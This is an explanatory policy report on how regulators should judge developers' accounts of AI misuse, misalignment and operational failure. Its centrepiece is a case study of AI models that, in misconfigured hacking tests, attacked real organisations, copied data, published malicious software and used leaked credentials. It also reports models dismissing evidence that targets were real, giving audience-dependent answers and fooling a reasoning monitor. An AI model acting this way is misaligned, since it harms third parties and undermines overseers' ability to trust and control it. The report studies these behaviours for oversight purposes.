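# How regulators should weigh AI developers' evidence on misuse and misalignment

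## What developers report and what regulators decide from it

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also produce most of the evidence about how dangerous those models are. These developers run the tests, hold the records of what users ask for and what the models do, and usually write the first account when something goes wrong. Regulators (public bodies that can demand information from developers, or restrict or penalise them) and legislators who hold inquiries work largely from those accounts.

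The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review by more than 100 independent experts, lists information asymmetry among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during training and how a model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate commercial reasons. The same review describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a regulator who acts early may impose useless or harmful rules, while one who waits for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. In November 2026, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* still described AI companies as the primary source of detail about the technology and its risks.

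Much of the argument over this evidence concerns attribution, meaning whether an incident or risk comes from people misusing a model, the model's own behaviour, a fault in the systems around it, or some mixture. Each cause calls for different remedies, and some cost the developer far more than others.

### Misuse, misalignment and operational failure

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might use a chatbot to write fundraising letters for a fake charity.

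Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developer or user intended, even though no person wants the harm. For example, a company might tell an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer, not just answer questions) to cut the company's storage costs. The agent might delete safety records because they take up space, then report that it removed only duplicates.

An operational failure is a human or technical fault around the model. Suppose a technician loads the wrong permissions file, which lets a model edit a hospital's appointment book when it should not be able to. A routine test command then deletes a day of appointments. The model followed the command, and nobody intended to harm the patients.

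Real cases seldom involve only misuse, only misalignment or only operational failure. Suppose a thief buys a stolen customer account and tells an AI agent to break into a bank's payroll system. The developer's identity check would have stopped him, but it has been down since a software update. The agent finds the bank too well defended and, without being told to, breaks into the bank's accounting firm instead. It then tells the thief that the files came from the bank. The thief's order is misuse, the broken identity check is an operational failure, and the unrequested break-in and false report are signs of misalignment. The developer could truthfully describe the incident as a customer's crime or a botched update, but either description would leave out what the model did.

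Published classifications divide these risks differently. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) separate misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The last are harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems with no single one at fault. They sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the measures that stop a bad human differ from those that stop a bad AI system. In their scheme, a misaligned system "knowingly" causes harm that the developer did not intend, whereas a system that makes a mistake does not know that harm will follow. They concede that they use "knowingly" very loosely, to include a bias that the model has picked up as a sort of instinct and harm that it makes no attempt to hide. They also define both misuse and misalignment relative to the developer's intent, so harm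 that the developer itself wanted would count as neither. That is a good reason for a regulator not to adopt the scheme unaltered.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts "operational failures" under malfunctions, but uses the phrase to mean unreliable output, such as invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. This is close to what Shah and colleagues call mistakes. Neither scheme has a separate heading for faults such as a technician using the wrong permissions file.

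The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the widest definition of misalignment. Its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* applies the word to any behaviour that diverges from what developers or users intended. This covers both a chatbot that advises someone to walk to a car wash and a model that lies in pursuit of a deeper goal. An invented fact is therefore a mistake for Shah and colleagues, a malfunction in the international review and mild misalignment for CSIS. If two developers each report a number of "misalignment incidents", a regulator can learn little from the numbers without knowing which definition each developer used. CSIS therefore wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop common templates for classifying and reporting such behaviour.

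Even with a shared definition, some findings would count as both misuse and misalignment. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on sabotage, mostly about harmful things that models might do without malicious instructions. It also reported that, in certain tests where the models operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help to efforts to make chemical weapons. Axios covered the report under the headline *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The headline is defensible, since the harm begins with a person who wants a weapon. But a model that knowingly helps against its developer's wishes also fits Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment, and someone who read only the headline would not have learned that the report was mainly about the models' own conduct.

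### The documents and what lies behind them

When a developer releases a new model, it publishes a system card describing the tests it ran, the results, and the safeguards (refusals, filters, account checks) that limit what users can obtain. Outsiders can read the scores and try the model once it is on sale. They generally cannot see the tests that the developer ran but did not report, most of the transcripts, or how the model behaves without its safeguards.

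A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose, and it can cover models that only the developer's own staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument rests on eight numbered claims, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Readers can follow the reasoning and object to it, but Anthropic keeps the test results and monitoring records that support each claim internal.

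Anthropic also withholds some of the text from the public. In a risk report written under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, it gives two grounds for redacting a passage: the passage might help someone misuse a model, or it might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. An internal team and some external reviewers get the full text, and Anthropic asks them whether the redactions are appropriate. The public version is also slightly out of date when it is published. The August report describes the position on 15 July, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this gap would have been fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

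METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models and reviews developers' claims, has seen evidence that the public has not. When it wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's report of February 2026, it had five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed public evidence, such as the system card, separately from the nonpublic evidence that Anthropic had supplied. Regulators would do well to do the same, because it shows which conclusions a third party could check.

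Access of this kind can affect the result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had redacted a lot from METR's work on Anthropic's pace of development, and that this made the work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details would help competitors go faster.

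A threat-intelligence report is a developer's account of malicious users it has detected on its service. The one Anthropic (2026) issued in September covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic gives each group its own internal label and judges uplift, meaning how much more harm the group did with AI than it would have done without it, by the speed, scale and depth of the group's operations. Outsiders see only the cases the company chose to write up, not the conversations or the users nobody caught. Each case also starts from a malicious person, so a regulator who reads only these reports will learn about misuse but not about what the models may be doing on their own.

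An incident report covers a particular event and is usually written by the developer, though an outside tester may write its own. Some laws now require a report to the authorities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during wrongly configured tests. Readers outside the company get a narrative and must trust the developer's search of its own logs, which can miss things even when the developer is trying to find them. Anthropic found the fourth case only after its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

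The last type is the reply to a legislator, which answers the questions put to the company and is likely to be its briefest explanation of the cause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One item is a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed the break-ins to the misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals. According to Calvin, the company later retreated from that position. A legislator who did not follow up after receiving the letter would have been left with the earlier explanation.

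### From cause to remedy

If the cause is misuse, the remedy is to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. Shah and colleagues list the usual methods, which are training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for users who try to get around the refusals, restricting the riskiest capabilities to vetted customers, and guarding the model's weights (its learned numbers) against theft. A developer can do all of this while continuing to build and sell models.

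Evidence of misalignment calls for more burdensome measures than evidence of misuse, because customer checks don't stop a model from acting badly for an honest customer, or for the developer's own engineers before it has any customers. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and close monitoring. CSIS wants policymakers to require containment, including limits on an agent's tools, isolation of high-risk systems and human approval for consequential actions. A regulator could go further and limit the developer's internal use of the model, or slow training until oversight methods catch up.

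Operational failures call for more routine remedies, such as security standards, checks that test environments are cut off from the internet, and rules for contractors. These failures can still bear on catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted a disclosure in the August risk report that filters against biological-weapons help had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. This operational failure weakened a safeguard against misuse, and better filters would not have helped because the filters were not running.

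If a regulator accepts that a bad network setting explains an incident when the model was also at fault, the developer repairs the setting and keeps the faulty model. A regulator who reads every faulty test as proof of misalignment may instead halt training when only the network needed fixing. Regulators can also confuse a misaligned model with one that is not yet good enough. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, draws this distinction. Greater capability helps a system that is merely unreliable, but it can make a misaligned one worse, as when a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets becomes better at finding them. A developer's assurance that the next version will fix the problem is therefore reasonable if the model is unreliable but alarming if it is misaligned.

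Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning models plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that faithfully does what its user wants will also do so for a murderer. The two authors think alignment methods could in principle avoid this side effect. To reduce the danger, they suggest robustness, controls that work whatever the model's aims, and above all good governance.

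Some measures help whatever the cause of an incident. Monitoring can catch a malicious customer, a model that exceeds its instructions or a test system that has reached the open internet, if it covers the relevant traffic. Restricted permissions limit the damage in all three cases, and preserved logs let investigators determine later which one occurred. CNAS notes that many of the same tools detect both misaligned models and models that an adversary has tampered with, and Shah and colleagues advise combining the measures for each cause when a scenario involves more than one. A regulator who does not yet know the cause can reasonably order these measures first and delay more disruptive ones, such as a halt to training, until the evidence is better, unless the possible harm is too grave to wait.

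To get from a developer's document to a decision, a regulator has to answer roughly these questions, in this order:

1. What did the user intend, what did the model do, and what failed around it?
2. What does the developer gain or lose by the explanation it offers?
3. How far should the document change the regulator's estimate of the risk, given that the developer chose what to publish?
4. If the claim is misuse, what shows that a person meant the harm, and how much did the model add to what that person could already do?
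5. If the claim concerns misalignment, what do the tests show about a model that may behave differently when it recognises a test?
6. What can independent evaluators confirm, and who sets the terms on which they work?
7. What should the regulator do when nobody outside the company can check the claim?
8. What should the law oblige developers to report, with what penalties, and how should it protect employees who contradict the official account?

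## Separating user intent, model behaviour and operational failure

To establish what the user intended, what the model did and what failed around it, an investigator can work through four steps:

1. List everything that contributed to the harm. Include deliberate choices, such as switching off a filter for a test, as well as faults.
2. For each item, ask whether the harm would have happened without it if everything else had stayed the same.
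3. Record the evidence for each answer and who holds it. Note whether it is a log, an experiment or only a statement by someone with an interest in the result.
4. Mark the answers that nobody can give yet, and return to them when new evidence arrives.

Lawyers call the question in step 2 the but-for test. For example, a museum guard leaves a side door unlocked, and a thief walks in and takes a painting. The painting would still be there if the guard had locked the door or if the thief had stayed at home. Both causes were necessary, so the museum can truthfully blame the unlocked door, but it can't conclude that the thief was not to blame. Nor does it make sense to attribute 60 per cent of the theft to the door and 40 per cent to the thief, since removing either cause would have prevented the whole loss.

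A misconfigured network and a misaligned model can contribute to the same incident. The open connection gives the model a way out but does not determine what the model does once outside, so proof that the network was open is not evidence that the model behaved well.

The test works only if the investigator specifies what would have replaced the cause he removes. He can remove the network fault by imagining the same model in a sealed environment, or the model's fault by imagining the same open network with a model that behaves as its developer intended, for example by stopping when it reaches a stranger's computer. A developer that considers only the sealed environment will always blame the network.

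The but-for test can also wrongly rule out causes. If a test environment has two open routes to the internet, closing either one alone would not change the outcome, so neither seems to matter until someone asks what would have happened with both closed. Investigators should therefore try removing causes together as well as one at a time.

AI incidents are easier to investigate than human ones in one respect, because an investigator can take the transcript up to just before the harmful act, change one fact, and run the model from that point many times. Anthropic calls this resampling. It is an experimental version of the but-for test of whether the act would have happened without that fact. Models don't act the same way every time, so the answer is often a rate rather than a yes or no.

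### Four break-ins during a contractor's tests

Anthropic's four test incidents of 2026 suit this procedure because the company published a good deal of evidence and changed its explanation over time. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret information, the flag. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the contractor Irregular built the exercises.

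Anthropic described the exercises' shared features in its assessment of 9 September. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, as is standard when developers measure what a model can do. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

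In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working, and seven later attempts also failed. The model looked for another way to finish, broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and attacked it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model copied user records and deleted an account.

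An internal research model, about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, lost its target when the machine shut down on a 24-hour timer. The model concluded that the internet it could reach was a replica built for the exercise. It broke into the systems of unrelated organisations, then stopped when it recognised one of them as a real company.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages for threats. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that vendor's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

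No person wanted any of this harm, so an investigator can rule out misuse quickly. The user's instructions were still one cause, because Anthropic's testers had told the models to attack something. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. The legal position also remains unsettled, even though nobody acted maliciously. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must open an investigation once a hacked organisation files a criminal complaint, although prosecutors' discretion varies by country.

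### Anthropic's changing explanation, July to September 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed the incidents involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model, which it had found by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. It described them as closer to operational failures because the models had apparently taken their real targets for part of a simulation. If so, the models had made an honest mistake and the main remedy was to close the connection.

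On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members of Congress wrote to Anthropic, asking it to publish the logs and answer 17 numbered questions. In question 16, they challenged the operational label. They wrote that the published support for it appeared to be the models' own written reasoning, and that Anthropic's earlier research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the stated belief in any other way, such as by rerunning the incidents with altered facts, and if not, why transcripts alone were enough to support the classification. They also asked whether Anthropic believed it had found every unauthorised action, and what prevented a complete count.

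Anthropic replied on 24 August but did not release the logs. The company told Casar that Mythos 5 had "correctly identified" that publishing its package would be a real attack if the environment were real, and had "nonetheless convinced itself" that it was in a simulation. This account was already hard to reconcile with a purely operational explanation, because a misconfigured network can put a real target within a model's reach but can't explain why the model reasoned its way out of a correct conclusion.

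Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, marked a clearer change, as the company no longer believed the incidents were "operational issues alone". It named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted new evidence to preserve their belief that they were in a simulation, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. It also kept part of its July explanation. The false statement about internet access may have led the models to doubt that the systems they saw were real, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic said it had not yet worked out how far the models knew their access was real, or whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs.

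Anthropic wrote in its August post that its "internal security posture" was not a contributing factor, because the break-ins started in a third party's environment. In the same post it conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of that environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. The company seems to have used "security posture" to mean the protection of its own systems, so both statements can be true. But if live monitoring would have stopped the runs, its absence was a necessary cause, and the omission was Anthropic's as well as the contractor's.

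In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar called the August reply insufficient and wrote that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. He wrote that it had not said how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, or what period and which models the first search covered. It also had not said whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, when the company began its review. He asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reading them. He also noted that the company had described follow-up experiments but revealed very little about their results.

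The attribution procedure needs several of these missing pieces of evidence. Network logs would show when each model first reached the outside world, regardless of what it wrote about its surroundings. If staff had ignored warnings, that would add a human cause to the list. Anthropic had assured Congress that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour, but Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs.

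On 9 September Anthropic published its full assessment and withdrew the July explanation. It attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment it called biased reasoning and recklessness. It also disclosed the Opus 4.6 incident. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff had found the transcripts missing from the first search. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Casar had been right to ask whether the review was complete, because in August it was not.

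The letter to Congress on Nathan Calvin's list of complaints is harder to place in this sequence because Calvin gives no date. In the passage he quotes, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Casar's quotations from the 24 August reply do not include this phrase, so it may come from that reply or from a later letter. If the letter was sent after 31 August, it contradicted what the company had already published. On the retreat that Calvin reported, Mowshowitz writes that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, agreed that this item and two others on the list "could have been handled better" and took responsibility. That concession concerns how the company handled the matter and does not correct the letter.

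"Misaligned goals" is narrower than misalignment. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, of coordination between agents or of attempts to evade oversight. A careful reader could therefore accept that the models had no misaligned goals of their own and still conclude that they acted against their developer's intentions. The main problem is the phrase "rather than", which presents the misconfiguration as a reason to doubt that anything was wrong with the models.

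### Why the models' own explanations were weak evidence

In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Quick disclosure had some value, and regulators should want early reports, but Anthropic was wrong to include a confident explanation in this one.

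The company's later experiments show how misleading the model's written reasoning could be. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action the model had taken, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. Even so, the model could evidently recognise real systems, but during the incident it usually wrote that they were fake.

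A more telling experiment changed the evidence just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. With signs that the target was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. If the July explanation had been right, correcting the mistaken belief should have changed the behaviour.

It did so only when researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. With that line in place, the model never pursued its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The belief therefore had some influence, and the July account was not simply false, but the model needed far more proof to stop than it had needed to continue.

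Mythos 5's answers also varied with the audience. When researchers interrupted the task to ask about possible harm, the model acknowledged it in 13% of answers. That rose to 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. An investigator who relied on interviewing the model would have got a different account depending on how they framed the question.

Anthropic also looked inside the model with a tool that turns its internal activity into written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the tool described an internal signal as a sign of reality. The tool can produce made-up descriptions, and Anthropic regards this evidence as inconclusive on its own. The company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

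The idea that the models mistook the internet for a simulation fits Opus 4.7 worst, because that model wrote plainly that it had found a real website with real users. When researchers questioned it, it said the company was real 89% of the time and said it had permission to enter the system 75% of the time. But when they then asked who had granted that permission, it conceded in every case that it had none. It had inferred permission from the similar name and from being able to reach the site, and it almost never questioned that inference during the attack.

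The research model comes closest to an honest mistake, since it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. But it read the evidence in a slanted way. Its reasoning treated 31% of the observations from that period as signs of a real system, whereas a fresh copy put the figure at 66%. Its decision to stop when it recognised a real company also looks less reassuring because, in reruns from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. As Anthropic points out, a small chance of stopping at each step could still make the model likely to stop eventually, unless its decisions are closely linked, in which case it might never stop.

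A model's explanation still has some value as evidence. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of its reruns, where edited or simulated surroundings may produce unusual behaviour, and it relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. The company has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as the same transcript with and without a warning, because a grading error would probably affect both. Regulators should also give these comparisons more weight than any single percentage. They should record a model's account of its own motives under statements, and require other supporting evidence before using it to establish a cause.

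### Which causes the harm required

The open internet connection is the easiest cause to assess. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, and it is hard to see how they could have. Models can escape a closed environment, as OpenAI's did before attacking Hugging Face, but Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open.

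The design of the exercises also mattered, more for some models than for others. In reruns of the original Opus 4.7 transcript, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of those actions were limited to reading. A firm prohibition from the operator cut it to zero, so one sentence in the prompt might have protected that company.

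The research model had lacked a way to end a broken task. When researchers offered it a penalty-free command for doing so, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone. Opus 4.6 had tried to use such a command and found that it did not work. In both cases a fault in the exercise left the model with an impossible task, which is when agents tend to look for other routes. Anthropic now addresses this by asking its testing partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable, list what is in scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

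Better instructions might have done less to stop Mythos 5. When researchers inserted a reminder of the task's limits right before the model's next step, it stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came in between, it stopped 40% of the time. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. The Mythos 5 run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so a rule at the top of the prompt could have lost much of its effect long before the model published anything.

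Switching off the safeguards was a deliberate decision rather than a malfunction, but it still counts as a cause. Anthropic reports that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents, and that the filters supervising its coding agents would have blocked two of them. The company also says that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. A different monitor, which reviews the models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim that the environment was simulated as true. Anthropic's staff had made the same error in July.

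Failure to detect belongs on the list for the later incidents. Opus 4.6 left its test environment in January by the same route that a model used in one of the later break-ins, and nobody noticed until August. If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed at the time, they could have closed that route months earlier.

To test whether the model's behaviour was also necessary, investigators have to keep the faulty set-up and change the model. Anthropic did this by recreating the conditions of the incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Taken at face value, these results suggest that using a newer model in the same misconfigured exercise would have prevented about five in eight of the harmful runs. A model that always stopped would have prevented all of them, so this comparison understates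 how much the behaviour mattered.

A serious caveat is that the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which it was. They might behave better with real targets, or they might recognise the test and behave differently because of it. Replays of the original transcripts also mostly favour the newer models, but Opus 5 almost always went ahead at the point where the research model began to engage neighbouring systems.

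The misalignment may have operational causes. In its August post, Anthropic suggested that the incidents were at least partly related to flawed training tasks, which reward a model for cheating or cannot be solved without it. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about such tasks, so the tasks stayed in use too long. To test the idea, the company trained a model on 80 tasks of this kind. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked third parties to a greater degree than several public models or the same model before that training.

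The September findings support this only in part. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning, and its rate did not rise during training, which counts against the idea that the tasks directly rewarded it. The recklessness may have a different origin. If flawed tasks did contribute, then an operational failure helped produce the misalignment, and classifying the incident under only one heading would leave out either the cause or the effect.

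For the Mythos 5 incident, a regulator's record might look like this:

| Contributing cause | Would the harm have happened without it? | Basis for the answer | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection | No | The package could not have left a sealed environment | Anthropic and Irregular, with any network logs they kept |
| No list of permitted targets | Somewhat less likely | Reruns with a reminder added | Testers with access to Mythos 5 |
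| Filters switched off for the test | Probably not | The company's tests of its released filters | Outsiders in part, using the published transcript |
| No live monitoring | Probably not | The company's tests of monitors it built afterwards | Anthropic |
| Biased reasoning and recklessness | Less likely, by an uncertain amount | Simulations with newer models | Testers with access to both generations of model |
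| Flawed training tasks | Unknown | The company's training experiments | Anthropic |

A record of this kind leads to several remedies. Isolation, clear limits and live monitoring would each have reduced the danger, and Anthropic says it has adopted them. But they would not have made Mythos 5 safe to use elsewhere with real access. Anthropic wrote that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of defence fail, and that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

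### What outsiders have confirmed

Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript with its September assessment, so others can dispute its reading of that incident. It had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, lasting an initial eight weeks with an option to extend. If the initial term began on 9 September, when Anthropic announced the agreement, it ended on 4 November.

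METR does not appear to have published any findings from that investigation by early November 2026. Two of its other publications are easy to mistake for such findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also treats the investigation of the hacking incidents as separate work.

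Some outside evidence about Mythos 5 comes from a different incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model continuing an attack after learning that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that exercise, so a connection left open by mistake cannot explain the behaviour.

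Kumari also mentions a similar incident involving Meta's Muse Spark model, and groups it with cases that exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. That description covers only failures in the systems around the model. Before accepting it as the explanation, a regulator would need Meta's transcripts, the instructions its testers gave, and reruns showing whether another model would have done the same in that environment.

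## What developers gain from each explanation

Meta attributed the Muse Spark break-in to a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That may be true, but it is also the explanation least damaging to Meta, because it places the fault in a contractor's test set-up and raises no doubt about the product. This benefit to Meta suggests that the company had little reason to investigate whether the model should have stopped once it got out, though it does not show a regulator what caused the break-in.

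### Gains and costs of each attribution

A developer that blames misuse shifts the fault to an attacker. This explanation also favours companies that keep their models' weights private, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove its safeguards. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim complained in December 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released an open-weight model with no sign of safety testing. He thought this strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China. US developers that keep their weights private would benefit from that policy whether or not his reasoning is sound.

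A developer that blames misuse admits that its own safeguards let the attacker through. Tighter checks also annoy honest customers. *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026), an opinion article hostile to Anthropic, relays reports that Nvidia and other US companies began restricting their use of Anthropic's models in September, partly because Anthropic had started keeping user data for 30 days for security review, with no way to opt out.

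A developer that blames its model risks lawsuits, orders to pause and lost sales. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over its own researchers' safety concerns, and a model earns no revenue while it is withheld. But the admission also advertises the model's abilities, because a model that breaks into companies unasked evidently has strong hacking skills. It can also help sell the replacement by giving customers a reason to upgrade. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* recounts that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that misaligned outcomes in one internal test had fallen to 3.4%, from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, which is much less useful as marketing.

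Evidence of misalignment also supports rules that large companies can afford far more easily than start-ups, because an audit or a secure computing centre costs roughly the same for both.

A developer that attributes an incident to an operational failure can suggest that the repair will be cheap, and can often share the blame with a contractor. But it also admits carelessness, which is a common ground for liability after an accident, and it may have to explain which other controls nobody was checking.

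| Explanation | What the developer gains | What it admits or risks | Evidence it has least reason to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An attacker takes the blame; support for closed models, customer checks and export controls | Its safeguards failed; tighter checks may drive customers away | Transcripts showing what the model did beyond the user's orders |
| Misalignment | Publicity for the model's abilities; support for rules that large firms can afford | Lawsuits, pauses, delayed products and lost sales | Records showing that staff left controls switched off or ignored warnings |
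| Operational failure | A cheap repair, sometimes with a contractor to share the blame | Negligence, and doubts about its other controls | Reruns that keep the fault and change the model |
| A mixture | A reputation for candour | Several of these costs at once, with no single repair to announce | Its view of how much each cause mattered |

The last column is probably the most useful to an investigator. If a developer blames an attacker, for example, the regulator should ask for the full transcripts before arguing about anybody's motives.

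### How the incentives shift

A company preparing to sell shares wants investors to see a powerful product with manageable risks. Evidence of misalignment makes the product look powerful but also makes its risks look harder to manage. An operational failure is easier to present, since the model looks capable and the company can say it has fixed the fault. Anthropic was in this position when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. The company had already submitted a confidential draft prospectus to US securities regulators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that some readers took Amodei's essay for a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he chose to take its worries at face value.

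After the sale, the company has shareholders who may sue over hidden risks but also dislike bad news. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, OReilly and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 7,800 filings in which companies told US investors about AI developments and found about two-thirds overwhelmingly positive. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, found that most acknowledge no AI risks in public, while those that do get little credit and may attract criticism. Most of these companies do not build frontier models, so the comparison is loose, but a newly listed developer will face some of the same pressure to keep quiet.

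Competition from open-weight models makes evidence of misuse more valuable to developers of closed models. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed US models by just over four months. As that gap shrinks, customers have less reason to pay for a closed model, and safety becomes a larger part of what its developer can offer them. Evidence of misalignment helps these developers less because it applies to closed models too. For example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had kept their weights private.

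When legislation is pending, a developer gains from whichever explanation leads to rules it can live with. If lawmakers are drafting customer checks, a developer that already has them gains by stressing misuse. If lawmakers are considering a halt to training, operational failure becomes an attractive explanation because it calls for a repair instead. Anthropic's retreat from its operational explanation could raise suspicion of such a motive, since its full assessment came out three days before Amodei published his call for a slowdown. But the experiments in that assessment are a better basis for judging it than its timing.

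### The regulatory-capture dispute

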